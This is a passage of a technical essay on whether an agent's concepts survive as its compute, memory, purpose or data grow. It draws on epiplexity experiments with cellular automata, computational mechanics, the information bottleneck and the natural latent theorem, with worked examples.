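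Computing time must also include training. A network with *N* parameters takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations to train on *D* tokens and 2*N* to process each test token. The total must stay within *T*.

In a first test on elementary automata, *transformers*, the type of network behind current language models, received a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 ticks later. Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's value. Over 48 ticks the flips cancel out and the row moves 48 places to the right, which the networks learned almost immediately. On Rule 30 they made no progress, and nearly everything counted as noise. Under Rule 54, from Wolfram's class 4, a cell flips if at least one of its neighbours is 1 and otherwise keeps its value. This rule gave a mixture of noise and structure, and its epiplexity was by far the highest of the three.

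Rule 30 is one of the sixteen rules for which Israeli and Goldenfeld found no exact summary, and the networks didn't find a useful approximate one either. But in another experiment, a transformer learned to predict Rule 30 over eight ticks. What counts as noise at 48 ticks therefore depends on the computing budget, as the definition implies.

### What a predictor has to learn in the Game of Life

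John Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton, shows what the learned structure might consist of. Each cell has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three of them are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The rule fits in a table of 18 bits, one for each combination of a cell's state and its number of live neighbours.

A square of four live cells never changes, because each of them has three live neighbours and no dead cell nearby has more than two. Three live cells in a line switch between horizontal and vertical at every tick, which makes them an *oscillator*. A *glider*, a pattern of five live cells, reappears every four ticks one place further along a diagonal. An observer who sees a glider on an otherwise empty board knows, without running the rule, that after 4,000 ticks it will be 1,000 places further along.

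Collisions make prediction harder. Two gliders may destroy each other or leave something else behind, depending on how and when they meet. An observer that can't run the rule has to learn the outcome of each kind of collision separately. It also has to recognise the objects in the starting position and know how fast each one moves. A program that contains this catalogue of objects, speeds and collisions is far longer than one that contains only the 18-bit rule and a loop to repeat it. Finzi and colleagues argue that the best catalogue grows without limit as the board gets larger.

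They use this idea to define emergence. Let Φ be one tick of a rule in a world of *n* cells, let Φᵏ be *k* ticks, and let X be a random starting state. One observer has the time budget T₁. The other has a budget T₂, which becomes larger than T₁ by any factor one likes as *n* grows. The system is *epiplexity-emergent* if, for some such budgets and some choice of *k* for each *n*,

S_T₁(Φ(X) | X) − S_T₂(Φ(X) | X) = Θ(1)

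S_T₁(Φᵏ(X) | X) − S_T₂(Φᵏ(X) | X) = ω(1)

The bar means that the observer sees the starting state and has to predict only the result. Both observers also know *n* and *k*. Θ(1) means that the difference stays within fixed limits, and ω(1) means that it grows beyond any limit. The two observers need about the same amount of structure to predict one tick, but the observer with less time needs more structure to predict many ticks, and the gap widens as the world grows.

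Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life satisfies this definition. They expect a proof to be difficult, because small changes to the rule can destroy the emergent behaviour. Their evidence that at least one system satisfies the definition comes from an experiment with Rule 54.

### The Rule 54 experiment

The networks again received rows of 64 cells, but now had to predict 64 ticks ahead. Finzi and colleagues produced each starting row by running the rule for 1,000 ticks from a random row, so that the brief initial disorder had died away. One kind of network predicted the final row directly. Another kind first predicted a series of intermediate rows, using the earlier ones to predict the next.

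The networks had 1 to 32 layers and widths of 16, 32, 64 or 128 (the width is how many numbers each layer passes on per token). The usual estimate of 12 × layers × width² gives roughly 3,000 to 6.3 million parameters, excluding those that encode the input. Each training step used 147,456 tokens. The test set had 100 million tokens of final rows, or about 1.6 million rows at one token per cell. Applying the smallest direct predictor to the test set takes about 1.2 trillion operations, and applying the largest takes about 2.5 quadrillion.

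Finzi and colleagues tried unrolling in 2, 4, 8 and 16 stages, and only the 16-stage version ever beat the direct predictor. The number of cases each stage has to learn may explain this. With 16 stages, each stage covers four ticks, over which a cell's value depends on nine cells, so there are 2⁹ = 512 cases. With eight stages, each stage covers eight ticks and 17 cells, so there are 2¹⁷ = 131,072. Unrolling also increases the description length and the computing time, because the intermediate rows count towards both. A 16-stage network processes 17 rows per example, including the starting row, while a direct predictor processes two. For networks of the same size, that is 8.5 times as much computing.

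At small budgets, the direct predictor gave a shorter total description than the unrolling network. As its budget grew, it improved and its epiplexity rose. Beyond a certain budget, the unrolling network did better, and the best predictor's total description length and epiplexity both dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think the direct predictor had been learning more and more kinds of moving pattern and the results of their collisions, while the unrolling network had probably learned the rule itself and was applying it repeatedly.

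The position of this threshold depends more on transformers than on Rule 54. An ordinary program that applies the rule needs 64 × 64 = 4,096 cell updates per example, or about 6.4 billion for the whole test set, which is far less work than the trillion-odd operations of the smallest network. Someone who knew the rule could have used brute force at every budget in the experiment. Because the formal definition of epiplexity allows any program, the epiplexity it defines was small all along. The rise and fall reflects what one type of network can learn from examples. Finzi and colleagues list their reliance on a fixed architecture as a possible source of error and expect such errors to be minor in most cases, but the error is large here.

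The networks also had to discover the rule, whereas an agent with settled physics would already know it. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, notes that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse once the learner has the simulator's code. But the code only helps a learner with enough compute to run it. Eight bits specify an elementary automaton, so telling an observer the rule can shorten its best total description by only about eight bits, plus a small constant. An observer in a world too large to simulate would still need a catalogue of patterns.

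### Which kind of change this is

If Finzi and colleagues are right about what the networks learned, crossing the threshold *retires* the old concepts, because the unrolling network doesn't need gliders. But the network still produces a complete row every four ticks, and anyone could find the gliders in those rows. The old concepts therefore remain computable, so the change is not a re-carving. It also meets the formal definition of a refinement, because a microstate determines the value of every summary.

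Below the threshold, it is unclear which kind of change took place. Larger networks may have kept the patterns that smaller ones had learned and added new ones, which would be refinement, or replaced them with a larger set whose boundaries fell in different places, which would be re-carving. The direct predictor's epiplexity would rise in either case, because it measures the program's length, not its content. Finzi and colleagues did not look for gliders inside the networks, so even the claim that the direct predictors used gliders is an inference. The direct and unrolling predictors were also separate networks, so no single agent in the experiment exchanged one set of concepts for another.

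### Evidence for concepts that depend on budget

The experiment supports premise 5 of the thesis, at least for this kind of learner. Although the world, the rule and the question stayed the same, the best description changed abruptly as the computing budget increased, and the stronger predictor ended up with the shorter description. An agent that expected growth only to add to its concepts would have been wrong here.

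This result is much weaker evidence that revision never ends. Once a predictor can run the basic rule exactly, it has nothing left to revise about that world. The networks could reach this point only because the world had just 64 cells and they ran on computers outside it. An agent embedded in its world can't do the same for the whole world, but it can for small, isolated parts. Chess tablebases, for example, store the exact result of every endgame position with few pieces.

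Finzi and colleagues say brute force is rarely feasible. With natural data, they expect more computing to reveal more structure. They suggest that a short program simulating the basic laws of physics might in principle replace all of that structure, but that no physically realisable observer could ever run it.

They also estimated how far the growth might go, using *scaling laws*, empirical formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. For a fixed body of 𝒟 tokens, the epiplexity approaches a limit as the computing budget grows:

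S_∞ = β/(1−β) · D₀^β · 𝒟^(1−β)

The constants β and D₀ describe how the loss falls as training data increase. For language, Finzi and colleagues use β = 0.285 and D₀ = 1.49 billion tokens. For a trillion tokens of text, the limit is then about 90 billion bits, or 11 gigabytes. Ten times as much text would raise it about fivefold. If the formula holds that far, an agent eventually stops finding new structure, however much computing power it gains, unless its data keep growing. This gives some support to premise 6, that the circumstances that matter go on changing, but only as long as new data keep arriving. The formula doesn't show whether the new structure would leave the old concepts in place.

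### The reply that brute force costs too much

Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis also cite differences in resources. Alfred Harwood argues in his 2024 essay *Abstractions are not Natural* that agents who share abstractions do so almost entirely because they are alike. In one of his examples, an agent moves a cursor around a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels and can flip the pixel under the cursor. It scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory can list what to do at each of the 36 positions, but a program under pressure to be short will use the categories "top half" and "bottom half". Spare memory makes the abstraction unnecessary here, much as spare time did for Rule 54.

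In a comment on Harwood's essay, Wentworth replies that the hypothesis is not limited to agents with similar resources, and accepts that it would count against the hypothesis if agents under different constraints failed to converge. He does require that the agents have fairly general abilities and that their circumstances reward these abilities. He thinks the natural abstractions of an environment form a discrete set, and that weak or specialised agents use some of them while a fully general agent needs nearly all. An agent could in principle be correct without them, but he expects this to take exponentially more computing (for a full quantum-level simulation, for example), exponentially more training data, or both. He therefore expects nearly all highly capable systems to use natural abstractions.

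Brute force doesn't always take exponential computation. For a cellular automaton, doubling both the number of cells and the number of ticks only quadruples the work. In the Rule 54 experiment, the predictor with the largest budget apparently didn't use gliders. Wentworth could fairly answer that predicting one automaton over one fixed interval is a narrow task that doesn't reward general abilities. So the experiment shows that the claim of exponential computation has to be argued for each kind of world, but it doesn't refute his hypothesis.

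The argument is stronger when the agent can't see the whole microstate. In another experiment by Finzi and colleagues, networks had to predict four ticks of Rule 30 on a row of 32 cells, with up to five of the starting cells hidden. The computation needed to reach the best possible loss grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as one would expect if a network tried every way of filling them in and discarded those that conflicted with the part of the result it had already seen. Five hidden cells can be filled in 32 ways, and a hundred in about 10³⁰. An embedded agent never sees most of its world's microstate, so exact reasoning at the lowest level takes far more computation for it than for the Rule 54 networks.

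Sometimes extra computing doesn't help at all. Finzi and colleagues also trained a network on the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos in which tiny errors grow exponentially. The network was given the starting state to only ten bits of precision and had to predict a state so far ahead that an initial error would have grown by a factor of about 10¹³. It did about as well as a network that wasn't given the starting state. It could learn only how often the system visits each part of its butterfly-shaped region, and its predictions matched those frequencies fairly well. Predicting the state by brute force would have required about 43 more bits of precision in the starting data. An agent that gained only computing power would therefore have no reason to give up this statistical summary.

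So Wentworth's reply works for most of what an embedded agent has to predict. But the only alternative to natural abstractions it rules out is using no abstractions at all. A different set of abstractions might be just as accurate and need just as little computation, as with the three equally good summaries of Rule 105. All three may belong to Wentworth's discrete set, since he allows agents to use only part of it, but then the set alone does not determine which concepts an agent will have.

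If the set is discrete and weaker agents use part of what stronger ones use, then any pattern that a small direct predictor relies on should also appear in the larger direct predictors, at every budget below the threshold. This could be tested on the Rule 54 networks. If the larger networks instead divided the rows into different patterns, concepts would have been redrawn in a world with a one-line law, well before brute force became feasible.

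## How the best summary changes with memory, purpose and data

It is hard to tell by looking inside a neural network whether extra capacity adds to its concepts or redraws them, but we can check this by hand in a world with four situations. Suppose the situations are equally common and lead to the outcomes 0, 2, 3 and 5. An agent assigns each situation one of *k* labels, remembers only the label, and predicts the average outcome for that label. It chooses the assignment that minimizes the mean squared error of its predictions.

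### Two labels, three labels, four

| Labels | Best grouping | Predictions | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {0, 2, 3, 5} | 2.5 | 3.25 |
| 2 | {0, 2}, {3, 5} | 1 and 4 | 1.0 |
| 3 | {0}, {2, 3}, {5} | 0, 2.5 and 5 | 0.125 |
| 4 | {0}, {2}, {3}, {5} | 0, 2, 3 and 5 | 0 |

Going from two labels to three changes where the best borders lie. The two-label agent divides outcomes into "low" and "high", with the border between 2 and 3. The three-label agent groups 2 and 3 together, so it can't tell from its middle label whether the outcome would have been "low" or "high". It could keep the old border by splitting only one of the old groups, as in {0, 2}, {3}, {5}, but its error would then be 0.5, four times the minimum for three labels.

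If the agent's goal was to bring about "low" outcomes, it now has the same problem as de Blanc's agent in the middle of the corridor, because the middle label counts as "low" with probability one half. The agent also can't translate an old record of "low" into the new labels, because that record could mean 0 or 2.

With a fourth label, the agent can compute "low" and "high" again, because the four-label summary refines both of the earlier ones. The agent therefore lost the old concept and then regained it as its memory grew. Whether growth appears to overturn concepts or preserve them depends on whether one looks only at the step from two labels to three or only at the step from three to four.

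If the agent keeps two labels but its purpose changes to answering the question "is the outcome above 4?", the best grouping becomes {0, 2, 3}, {5}, which always gives the right answer. With the old grouping, {0, 2}, {3, 5}, the agent would be wrong a quarter of the time, no better than an agent with no labels that always answers "no". Neither grouping can be computed from the other, so this is also a re-carving. The three-label agent can keep its labels, because {5} already answers the question. Its labels would be inadequate only if the question were "is the outcome above 2.5?"

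### The smallest summary that predicts as well as the whole past

In *computational mechanics*, a theory that the physicist James Crutchfield and others developed from the late 1980s, the target is much wider than one outcome. An agent watches a stream of symbols and wants the right probabilities for everything that might follow. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, put two pasts in the same *causal state* if

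P(future | past) = P(future | past′)

for every possible future. The agent then needs to remember only which causal state it is in, since the rest of the past makes no difference to its predictions.

In one stream of 0s and 1s, a 0 is always followed by a 1, while after a 1 either symbol is equally likely. The stream's two causal states are "the last symbol was 0" and "the last symbol was 1". Crutchfield and Ellison (2007), in *Optimal Causal Inference*, report that the last three symbols contain about 2.25 bits of information and the causal state contains 0.92 bits. The other 59 per cent of the information in those symbols is useless for prediction. The 0.92 bits is the stream's *statistical complexity*, which *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) describes as the minimum information needed to reproduce the process.

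Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that the causal states are the unique smallest summary that predicts as well as the whole past. If another summary gave the same label to two pasts with different probabilities for the future, it would lose the difference between them and predict worse than the pasts themselves. So in any summary that predicts as well as the whole past, two pasts with the same label must share a causal state, which means that the label determines the causal state. *What Is a Macrostate?* describes every such summary as a refinement of the causal states (leaving aside pasts whose total probability is zero).

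This is about the strongest support the idea of permanent concepts could get. If two agents both predict the same stream as well as possible, both can compute its causal states, even if their brains and histories differ. An agent that predicts this well and then gains memory may add detail, but it can't lose the causal states without predicting worse.

The result assumes that the agent cares about the whole future. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that an agent can approach the causal states gradually, by grouping pasts according to the next symbol, then the next two, then the next three. Each grouping refines the one before, so an agent whose horizon lengthens in this way only has to split its existing groups. But a purpose can also shift to a different part of the future without covering more of it. The repeating stream 00110011… has four causal states, one for each phase of the cycle,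 which can be labelled by the next two symbols (00, 01, 11 or 10). An agent that cares only about the next symbol groups the states as {00, 01} and {11, 10}. An agent that cares only about the symbol after next groups them as {00, 10} and {01, 11}, which does not refine the first grouping.

It also assumes the agent has room for all the causal states. In the world of four outcomes, no two situations lead to the same outcome, so a summary that predicts perfectly needs four labels. The results for two and three labels apply only to an agent without room for all four.

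### Paying for memory by the bit

An agent that can't store all the causal states has to give up some accuracy. The *information bottleneck* is a method for doing this as cheaply as possible. It uses *mutual information*, written I[A; B], which is the number of bits that knowing A saves, on average, in describing B. Still and colleagues apply the method to prediction by choosing the summary R that maximises

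I[R; future] − λ · I[past; R].

The first term measures how well R predicts, and the second measures how much of the past the agent stores. λ sets the penalty for each bit of memory. When λ is large, the best summary has a single label and predicts nothing. Still and colleagues prove that as λ falls towards zero, the best summary becomes exactly the causal states. When λ is exactly zero, however, every fully predictive summary scores equally well. The penalty on memory therefore singles out the causal states, and an agent without that penalty has no particular reason to choose them, although it could always compute them.

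At prices in between, the method assigns labels by chance. The probability that a past receives the label *r* is

P(r | past) ∝ P(r) · exp(−D/λ),

where D measures how badly *r* predicts what follows that past. These probabilities drift smoothly as the price changes, but the number of labels changes in jumps, which Still and colleagues compare to phase transitions such as freezing. The stream 00110011… has an extreme jump. Each bit of memory buys exactly one bit of prediction there, so if a bit of memory costs less than a bit of prediction is worth, the agent should store all four phases, and if it costs more, the agent should store nothing. Two-label summaries are worth having only at the break-even price. Still and colleagues display one of them, which groups the phases by whether the next two symbols are equal. The two groupings from the previous section capture one bit as well, so the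 method scores all three alike, much as the three one-bit summaries of Rule 105 had equally simple laws.

In other streams, a smaller summary can keep a disproportionately large share of the predictive information. One of Still and colleagues' examples repeats a cycle of two random bits followed by a third that is 1 when the two differ. With pasts of three symbols and futures of two, this stream has eight causal states. The best four-label summary is a third of the size of the full one and captures half of the predictive information, and a summary 70 per cent of the size captures 90 per cent. Each of the four labels merges two causal states, so an agent that later has enough memory for all eight only needs to split its existing labels. If an agent moves from one incomplete summary to another, the new labels may not be subdivisions of the old ones.

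Whether it re-carves on the way can depend on how memory is charged for. The agent with four outcomes had a limit on its *number* of labels. Suppose instead that it pays λ for each bit it stores on average, and can save bits by using short codes for common labels. The even grouping {0, 2}, {3, 5} takes one bit. The lopsided grouping {0}, {2, 3, 5} takes only 0.81 bits, because one label comes up three times as often as the other, and its error is 1.17, not much worse than 1.0. If the agent adds λ times its bits to its error and gives each situation one definite label, then as the price falls its best groupings are:

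- one label for everything, when λ is above about 2.57
- {0}, {2, 3, 5} or its mirror image {0, 2, 3}, {5}, down to about 1.51
- {0}, {2, 3}, {5}, down to 0.25
- all four situations apart, below that

Every step is a refinement, and {0, 2}, {3, 5} is never the best choice, however heavily memory use is penalized. The regrouping came from the limit on the number of labels. Both ways of measuring memory use are realistic. An agent that writes long records can save space by using short codes for common labels, but one that keeps its current label in a fixed slot needs room for any label that might come up.

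### Moving to a new class of model

Some streams have infinitely many causal states, so no finite list of labels can predict them perfectly. In *The Calculi of Emergence*, Crutchfield (1994) describes what an agent should do in this case. The agent starts with the simplest kind of model and makes it more accurate. If the model keeps growing as the agent uses more data, and its size approaches the agent's capacity, the agent looks for regularities among the model's states. Groups of states that behave alike become the states of a new and more powerful kind of model, a step Crutchfield calls *innovation*. The agent repeats this until it reaches a kind of model that gives a finite description of the stream.

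His simplest example amounts to the following. Someone tosses a fair coin with sides A and B at every tick, and an instrument shows 0 when a B is followed by an A, and 1 otherwise. The agent sees only the instrument. After a 0, it knows that the last toss was A. If it then sees three 1s, the three tosses must have been AAA, AAB, ABB or BBB, all equally likely, so the last toss was B with probability 3/4 and the next symbol is 0 with probability 3/8. After *c* 1s in a row, the probability of a 0 is

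P(0) = c / (2(c + 1)).

The formula gives a different prediction for every *c*, the number of 1s since the last 0, so there are infinitely many causal states. An agent that can only list states has to treat some of them as one, for example all runs of five or more 1s. An agent that invents a counter needs only the counter and the formula.

This innovation makes a great difference to the agent, but it isn't a re-carving. The value of the counter is the causal state, and anyone who has it can work out which of the old, lumped states applied. The counter doesn't abolish the memory limit either, since a run of a million 1s takes 20 bits to count. What the agent gains is that its memory now grows with the logarithm of the run. (Long runs are rare, so even the infinite list takes only about 2.7 bits on average, another case where counting labels and counting bits give very different pictures.)

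The same thing happens in the logistic map, a standard equation of chaos theory, at the point where its behaviour turns from periodic to chaotic. Crutchfield recorded each value only as 0 or 1, depending on which half of the range it fell in. One reconstruction of the stream had 47 states, and longer stretches of data kept adding more. But the states were arranged so regularly that a finite machine with two stored strings could replace them. The strings start as A = 0 and B = 1, and at each update A becomes BB while B becomes BA. This gives 11 and 10, then 1010 and 1011, then 10111011 and 10111010, and so on. An agent that didn't switch to this kind of machine would mistake some of the pattern for noise, however long it watched.

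Crutchfield's coin example also shows how much causal states depend on the data. With an instrument that displayed A or B directly, the agent would see an ordinary fair coin, which has a single causal state, so the agent would have nothing to remember. The infinite list came from what Crutchfield calls selecting the wrong instrument. The uniqueness theorem applies to each stream of observations separately. An agent that replaces its sensors gets a new stream, whose causal states may differ from the old ones.

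Crutchfield suggests that innovation in nature is open-ended. His worked examples support this only in part, because most of them reach a final level of description. The model of the coin needed a counter and the model of the logistic map needed stored strings, but neither needed anything more. In Rule 18, a random-looking cellular automaton, the last level consists of boundaries that wander at random and vanish when they meet. He was unsure only about Rule 54, which Finzi and colleagues later used, where even a description in terms of moving particles might not be finite. His argument for open-endedness relies mainly on worlds where an agent's environment consists of other agents that are also innovating, so the agent may have to keep learning for as long as they do.

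### What the agent wants to predict

The theory of causal states leaves no room for purpose, because the agent wants to predict everything. Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems*, make purpose an explicit input. In their framework, *state-space compression*, the problem supplies four things: the microstates and how they evolve, the quantity that the scientist wants to predict, a measure of how bad an error is, and weights for how much each future time matters. The scientist then chooses three more:

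- a map π from microstates to macrostates
- a rule φ for how the macrostates evolve
- a map ρ from macrostates to predictions

The best choice minimizes the sum of prediction error, the computing needed to run φ and ρ, and the effort of measuring or computing the first macrostate.

One of their illustrations is a flock of *N* birds. A microstate consists of 6*N* numbers, three for each bird's position and three for its velocity, so a thousand birds need 6,000. If the scientist wants to know only where the centre of the flock will be, 15 numbers may be enough: three for the centre, three for the total momentum and nine for an ellipsoid fitted to the flock's shape. If the scientist instead wanted to know whether one particular bird would get lost, most of the 15 would be useless.

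In another illustration, a partition slides at a known, slow rate along a cylinder with gas on both sides, and the scientist wants to predict the temperature and pressure of each gas. The best macrostate is the position of the partition alone. It leaves out temperature, even though the scientist wants to predict it, because the starting temperatures are fixed and can be built into the map ρ. This works for one cylinder with one history. Someone working with many cylinders, filled differently, would need temperature or something equivalent in the summary. A summary made for a narrow purpose can therefore omit a concept that a broader purpose would require.

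The framework makes the best summary depend on purpose by definition, so it can't serve as evidence that real purposes require very different summaries. Wolpert and colleagues' explanation of why physicists use temperature and pressure supports the opposite view. They say these predict many quantities of interest with very little computation. If a summary is good for most of the purposes an agent is likely to have, the agent will seldom need to replace it when its purpose changes. The framework also deals sensibly with the nearly worthless summaries of Rule 110, which take little computation to run but predict hardly anything anyone would want to know.

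### What limited data can support

An agent with plenty of memory may still have too little data to use it well. Suppose the outcomes in the four situations vary around 0, 2, 3 and 5 with a standard deviation of 10. The agent has to estimate the average outcome for each label from *n* observations, spread evenly over the situations. Each label adds 100/*n* to the agent's expected squared error, on top of the error from grouping the situations.

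| Observations | 1 label | 2 labels | 3 labels | 4 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.75 | 6.00 | 7.63 | 10.00 |
| 80 | 4.50 | 3.50 | 3.88 | 5.00 |
| 200 | 3.75 | 2.00 | 1.63 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.35 | 1.20 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

The best number of labels rises from one to four as the data accumulate. Between 80 and 200 observations, the best grouping changes from {0, 2}, {3, 5} to {0}, {2, 3}, {5}, the same re-carving as before, although memory is now unlimited. (The table gives the agent the best grouping for free. If it had to find the grouping from the same observations, it would need more of them.)

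Still and colleagues correct for limited data in a similar way. They take a summary's apparent predictive information and subtract an amount proportional to its number of states. For 100 symbols from the stream in which 0s are never adjacent, they subtract about 0.023 bits per state, and the corrected score is highest for two states, the true number. Without the correction, chance patterns in the sample can make it seem that there are more than two states.

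In *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* (2018), Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues choose the *prior* that maximises the mutual information between a model's parameters and the data that the experiment will produce. The prior is the probability that a statistician gives to each setting of the parameters before seeing any data. When the data are too few to determine many of the parameters, this prior puts its weight on the edges of the range of possible settings, where some parameters drop out and a simpler model remains. If the model is a sum of two exponential decays, for example, one edge is where the two rates are equal, so there is only one rate to estimate. With enough data to determine every parameter, the weight spreads over the interior of the range, where the full model applies.

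For a single toss of a coin of unknown bias, the prior that maximises the information gained gives probability one half to "always heads" and one half to "always tails", because one toss can at most separate those two. For two tosses, the prior also includes a fair coin, with probability 2/17. The prior therefore describes what the experiment can distinguish. It would be a strange description of anyone's beliefs about coins, since those shouldn't depend on how many tosses are planned.

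More data need not move any boundaries in this approach, because the model with one decay rate is a special case of the model with two. In the four-outcome world, however, more data did move a boundary, and the new summary can't reproduce the old one. Both examples support the claim that the best summary depends on the data. *Minimax entropy* (2025), which studies how to choose a model's features, likewise describes a spectrum of useful models for a given system, ordered by complexity.

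### Keeping every old summary, and what it costs

A defender of permanent concepts can give a good reply to most of this by pointing out that a rich enough model can compute every earlier summary. The four-label agent can still use "low" and "high", "above 4", or the middle group. In general, an agent that stores the causal states of a stream can work out any coarser summary that predicts the same stream less well.

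The reply works even when data are limited, if the agent has enough memory. In the noisy version of the four-outcome world, the agent can keep all four averages and move each partway towards the overall average, a method called *shrinkage*. With the best amount of shrinkage, its expected error is 2.99 after 80 observations and 1.53 after 200, compared with 3.50 and 1.63 for the best grouping. Shrinkage does better at every sample size in the table, and because the agent never merges anything, it has no group boundaries to move. Wolpert and colleagues mention a related finding from research on causal states, that coarse models were generally more accurate when researchers derived them from finer models than when they built them directly from data.

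Keeping every summary takes memory, however. To preserve both {0, 2}, {3, 5} and {0}, {2, 3}, {5}, an agent needs four labels, because together the two summaries separate all four situations. Preserving ten unrelated two-label summaries takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 labels. An agent with only three labels can't follow the defender's advice to keep everything, and an embedded agent will usually have too few labels to do so for the world as a whole.

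Running a detailed model also takes computation. *A quantitative definition of organismality and its application to lichen* (2016), a later application of state-space compression, notes that if only accuracy mattered, the best summary would be the microstate itself. Most earlier methods for simplifying models account for the loss of accuracy, and some account for the computation needed to find the simpler model, but few account for the computation needed to run it. Wolpert and colleagues point out that a model with slightly more variables can take less computation to run if fewer of them affect one another. So the version of a model that keeps an agent's old concepts may sometimes also be the faster one.

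Because of computational irreducibility, recovering a concept from a summary can take a lot of computation, which the definition of refinement doesn't count. An agent that stores only the starting state, the law and the date has formally kept all its concepts, but it might have to simulate the world from the beginning to work out any one of them.

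## The natural latent theorem: when an old concept must survive in a new model

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is a forecast about which concepts capable agents will learn. Such forecasts are hard to prove because two models can make exactly the same predictions with quite different internal parts, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made well known. Yet babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have much the same candidate meanings in mind as the adults who talk to them. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from both points and proves a result narrower than the forecast, giving conditions under which a concept from an old model must be computable from any new model that explains the same observations.

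Shalizi and Crutchfield's theorem about causal states gives a similar guarantee, but only for summaries that an agent computes from the past of a stream. The natural latent theorem allows the new model to contain any hidden variables, which makes it the strongest general result in favour of permanent concepts.

### Two agents with the same predictions

A *latent variable*, or *latent*, is something an agent doesn't observe directly but includes in its model to explain what it does observe. Suppose Alice and Bob both predict two observables, X₁ and X₂, such as two small patches of a photograph of a bicycle. Alice explains the connection between the patches with a latent Λᴬ, and Bob with a latent Λᴮ. The theorem uses three conditions.

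- *Agreement*: both agents give every pair of observations the same probability, Pᴬ(x₁, x₂) = Pᴮ(x₁, x₂).
- *Mediation*: once someone knows the latent, the observables are independent, P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) · P(x₂ | λ).
- *Redundancy*: either observable alone is enough to determine the latent, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1.

The bicycle's colour is redundant if each patch shows it. It also mediates if the patches have nothing else in common. If both patches reveal whether the day was sunny, the colour explains only part of their connection. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*.

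Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two agents agree and that each agent's latent mediates. They prove that Alice can then be sure of computing her latent from Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

### The proof

The main step is that any mediating latent determines any redundant one. Let Λ mediate between X₁ and X₂, and let Λ′ be redundant, so that it equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Given a value λ of Λ, let *p* be the probability that Λ′ has some particular value *v*. The events "f₁(X₁) = v" and "f₂(X₂) = v" then each have probability *p* given λ. Mediation makes them independent given λ, so they happen together with probability *p*². But they are the same event, so they happen together with probability *p*. Therefore *p* = *p*², which means that *p* is 0 or 1 for every *v*, and so λ determines the value of Λ′.

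If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's mediating latent determines it. The same argument shows that two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so the observables have at most one natural latent, apart from relabelling.

The converse holds because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. It mediates trivially, since nothing about X₁ remains uncertain once he knows it. He could equally use X₂. To guarantee that her latent is a function of his in both cases, Alice needs one that is a function of X₁ alone and also a function of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. This half of the theorem therefore relies on Bob making an unnatural choice, since few people would explain a patch of a photograph by pointing to the patch. If Alice could assume more about how he builds his models, a weaker condition might be enough.

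Exact redundancy is rare in practice, but the theorem tolerates errors. Write H(A | B) for the number of bits of uncertainty about A that remain for someone who knows B. For two observables,

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I[X₁; X₂ | Λ] + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂).

The first term on the right is the mediation error, the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once someone knows Λ. The other two are the redundancy errors. The inequality follows from two simpler ones:

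H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I[Λ′; X₁ | Λ] + H(Λ′ | X₁)

I[Λ′; X₁ | Λ] ≤ I[X₂; X₁ | Λ] + H(Λ′ | X₂)

In the first, the uncertainty that Λ leaves about Λ′ splits into a part that X₁ would resolve and a part that would remain even given X₁. In the second, Λ′ can reveal more about X₁ than X₂ does only through the part of Λ′ that X₂ doesn't determine.

### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example in which Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. She considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. If heads count as 1 and tails as 0, the median of a batch is the result that came up more often.

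The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median of the first batch is approximately redundant, because the first batch determines it exactly and the second leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. Most of this uncertainty comes from nearly fair coins. A thousand flips give the bias to within roughly 0.03, so the median is substantially uncertain for about 6 per cent of coins, with about one bit of uncertainty for each.

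Wentworth and Lorell's general bound is the mediation error plus twice the larger redundancy error, or about 0.12 bits. The inequality above uses the two redundancy errors separately. One of them is zero, so the bound falls to 0.058 bits. Someone who knows the bias actually has about 0.04 bits of uncertainty about the median. So any model that includes the coin's bias contains the old concept "mostly heads" almost perfectly.

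The median is not a natural latent, though, because it doesn't mediate. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for less than 1 bit of that. If Carol instead recorded which of ten equal bands the first batch's share of heads falls in, only about 1 bit would be left unexplained, but the uncertainty about her record for someone who saw only the second batch would rise to 0.44 bits. Using finer bands improves mediation but weakens redundancy.

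More data change the best compromise. With batches of 100,000 flips, the ten bands would leave about 3.9 bits unexplained, because the batches now share much more information about the bias. A hundred bands would return both errors to roughly their earlier sizes. If Carol creates them by cutting each old band into ten, the new latent refines the old one, which can still be computed from it. So even in one of the theorem's own examples, the approximate natural latent becomes finer as data accumulate.

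### When there is nothing natural to find

Natural latents don't always exist. Redundancy requires some function of X₁ to always equal some function of X₂, and mediation requires that the two observables have no other connection. Suppose two bits agree 90 per cent of the time. All four combinations can occur, so the only variable that both bits determine is a constant, which doesn't account for their correlation. Alice might use the first bit as her latent and Bob the second. Both latents mediate exactly and both agents make the same predictions, but each agent's latent leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the other's.

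Causal states are often unnatural in this sense too. In the stream where every 0 is followed by a 1, the causal state is the last symbol. A future that begins with 0 shows that the last symbol was 1, but a future that begins with 1 could follow either symbol. Only the past determines the causal state, so Bob could explain the connection between past and future with a latent from which nobody could recover the causal state.

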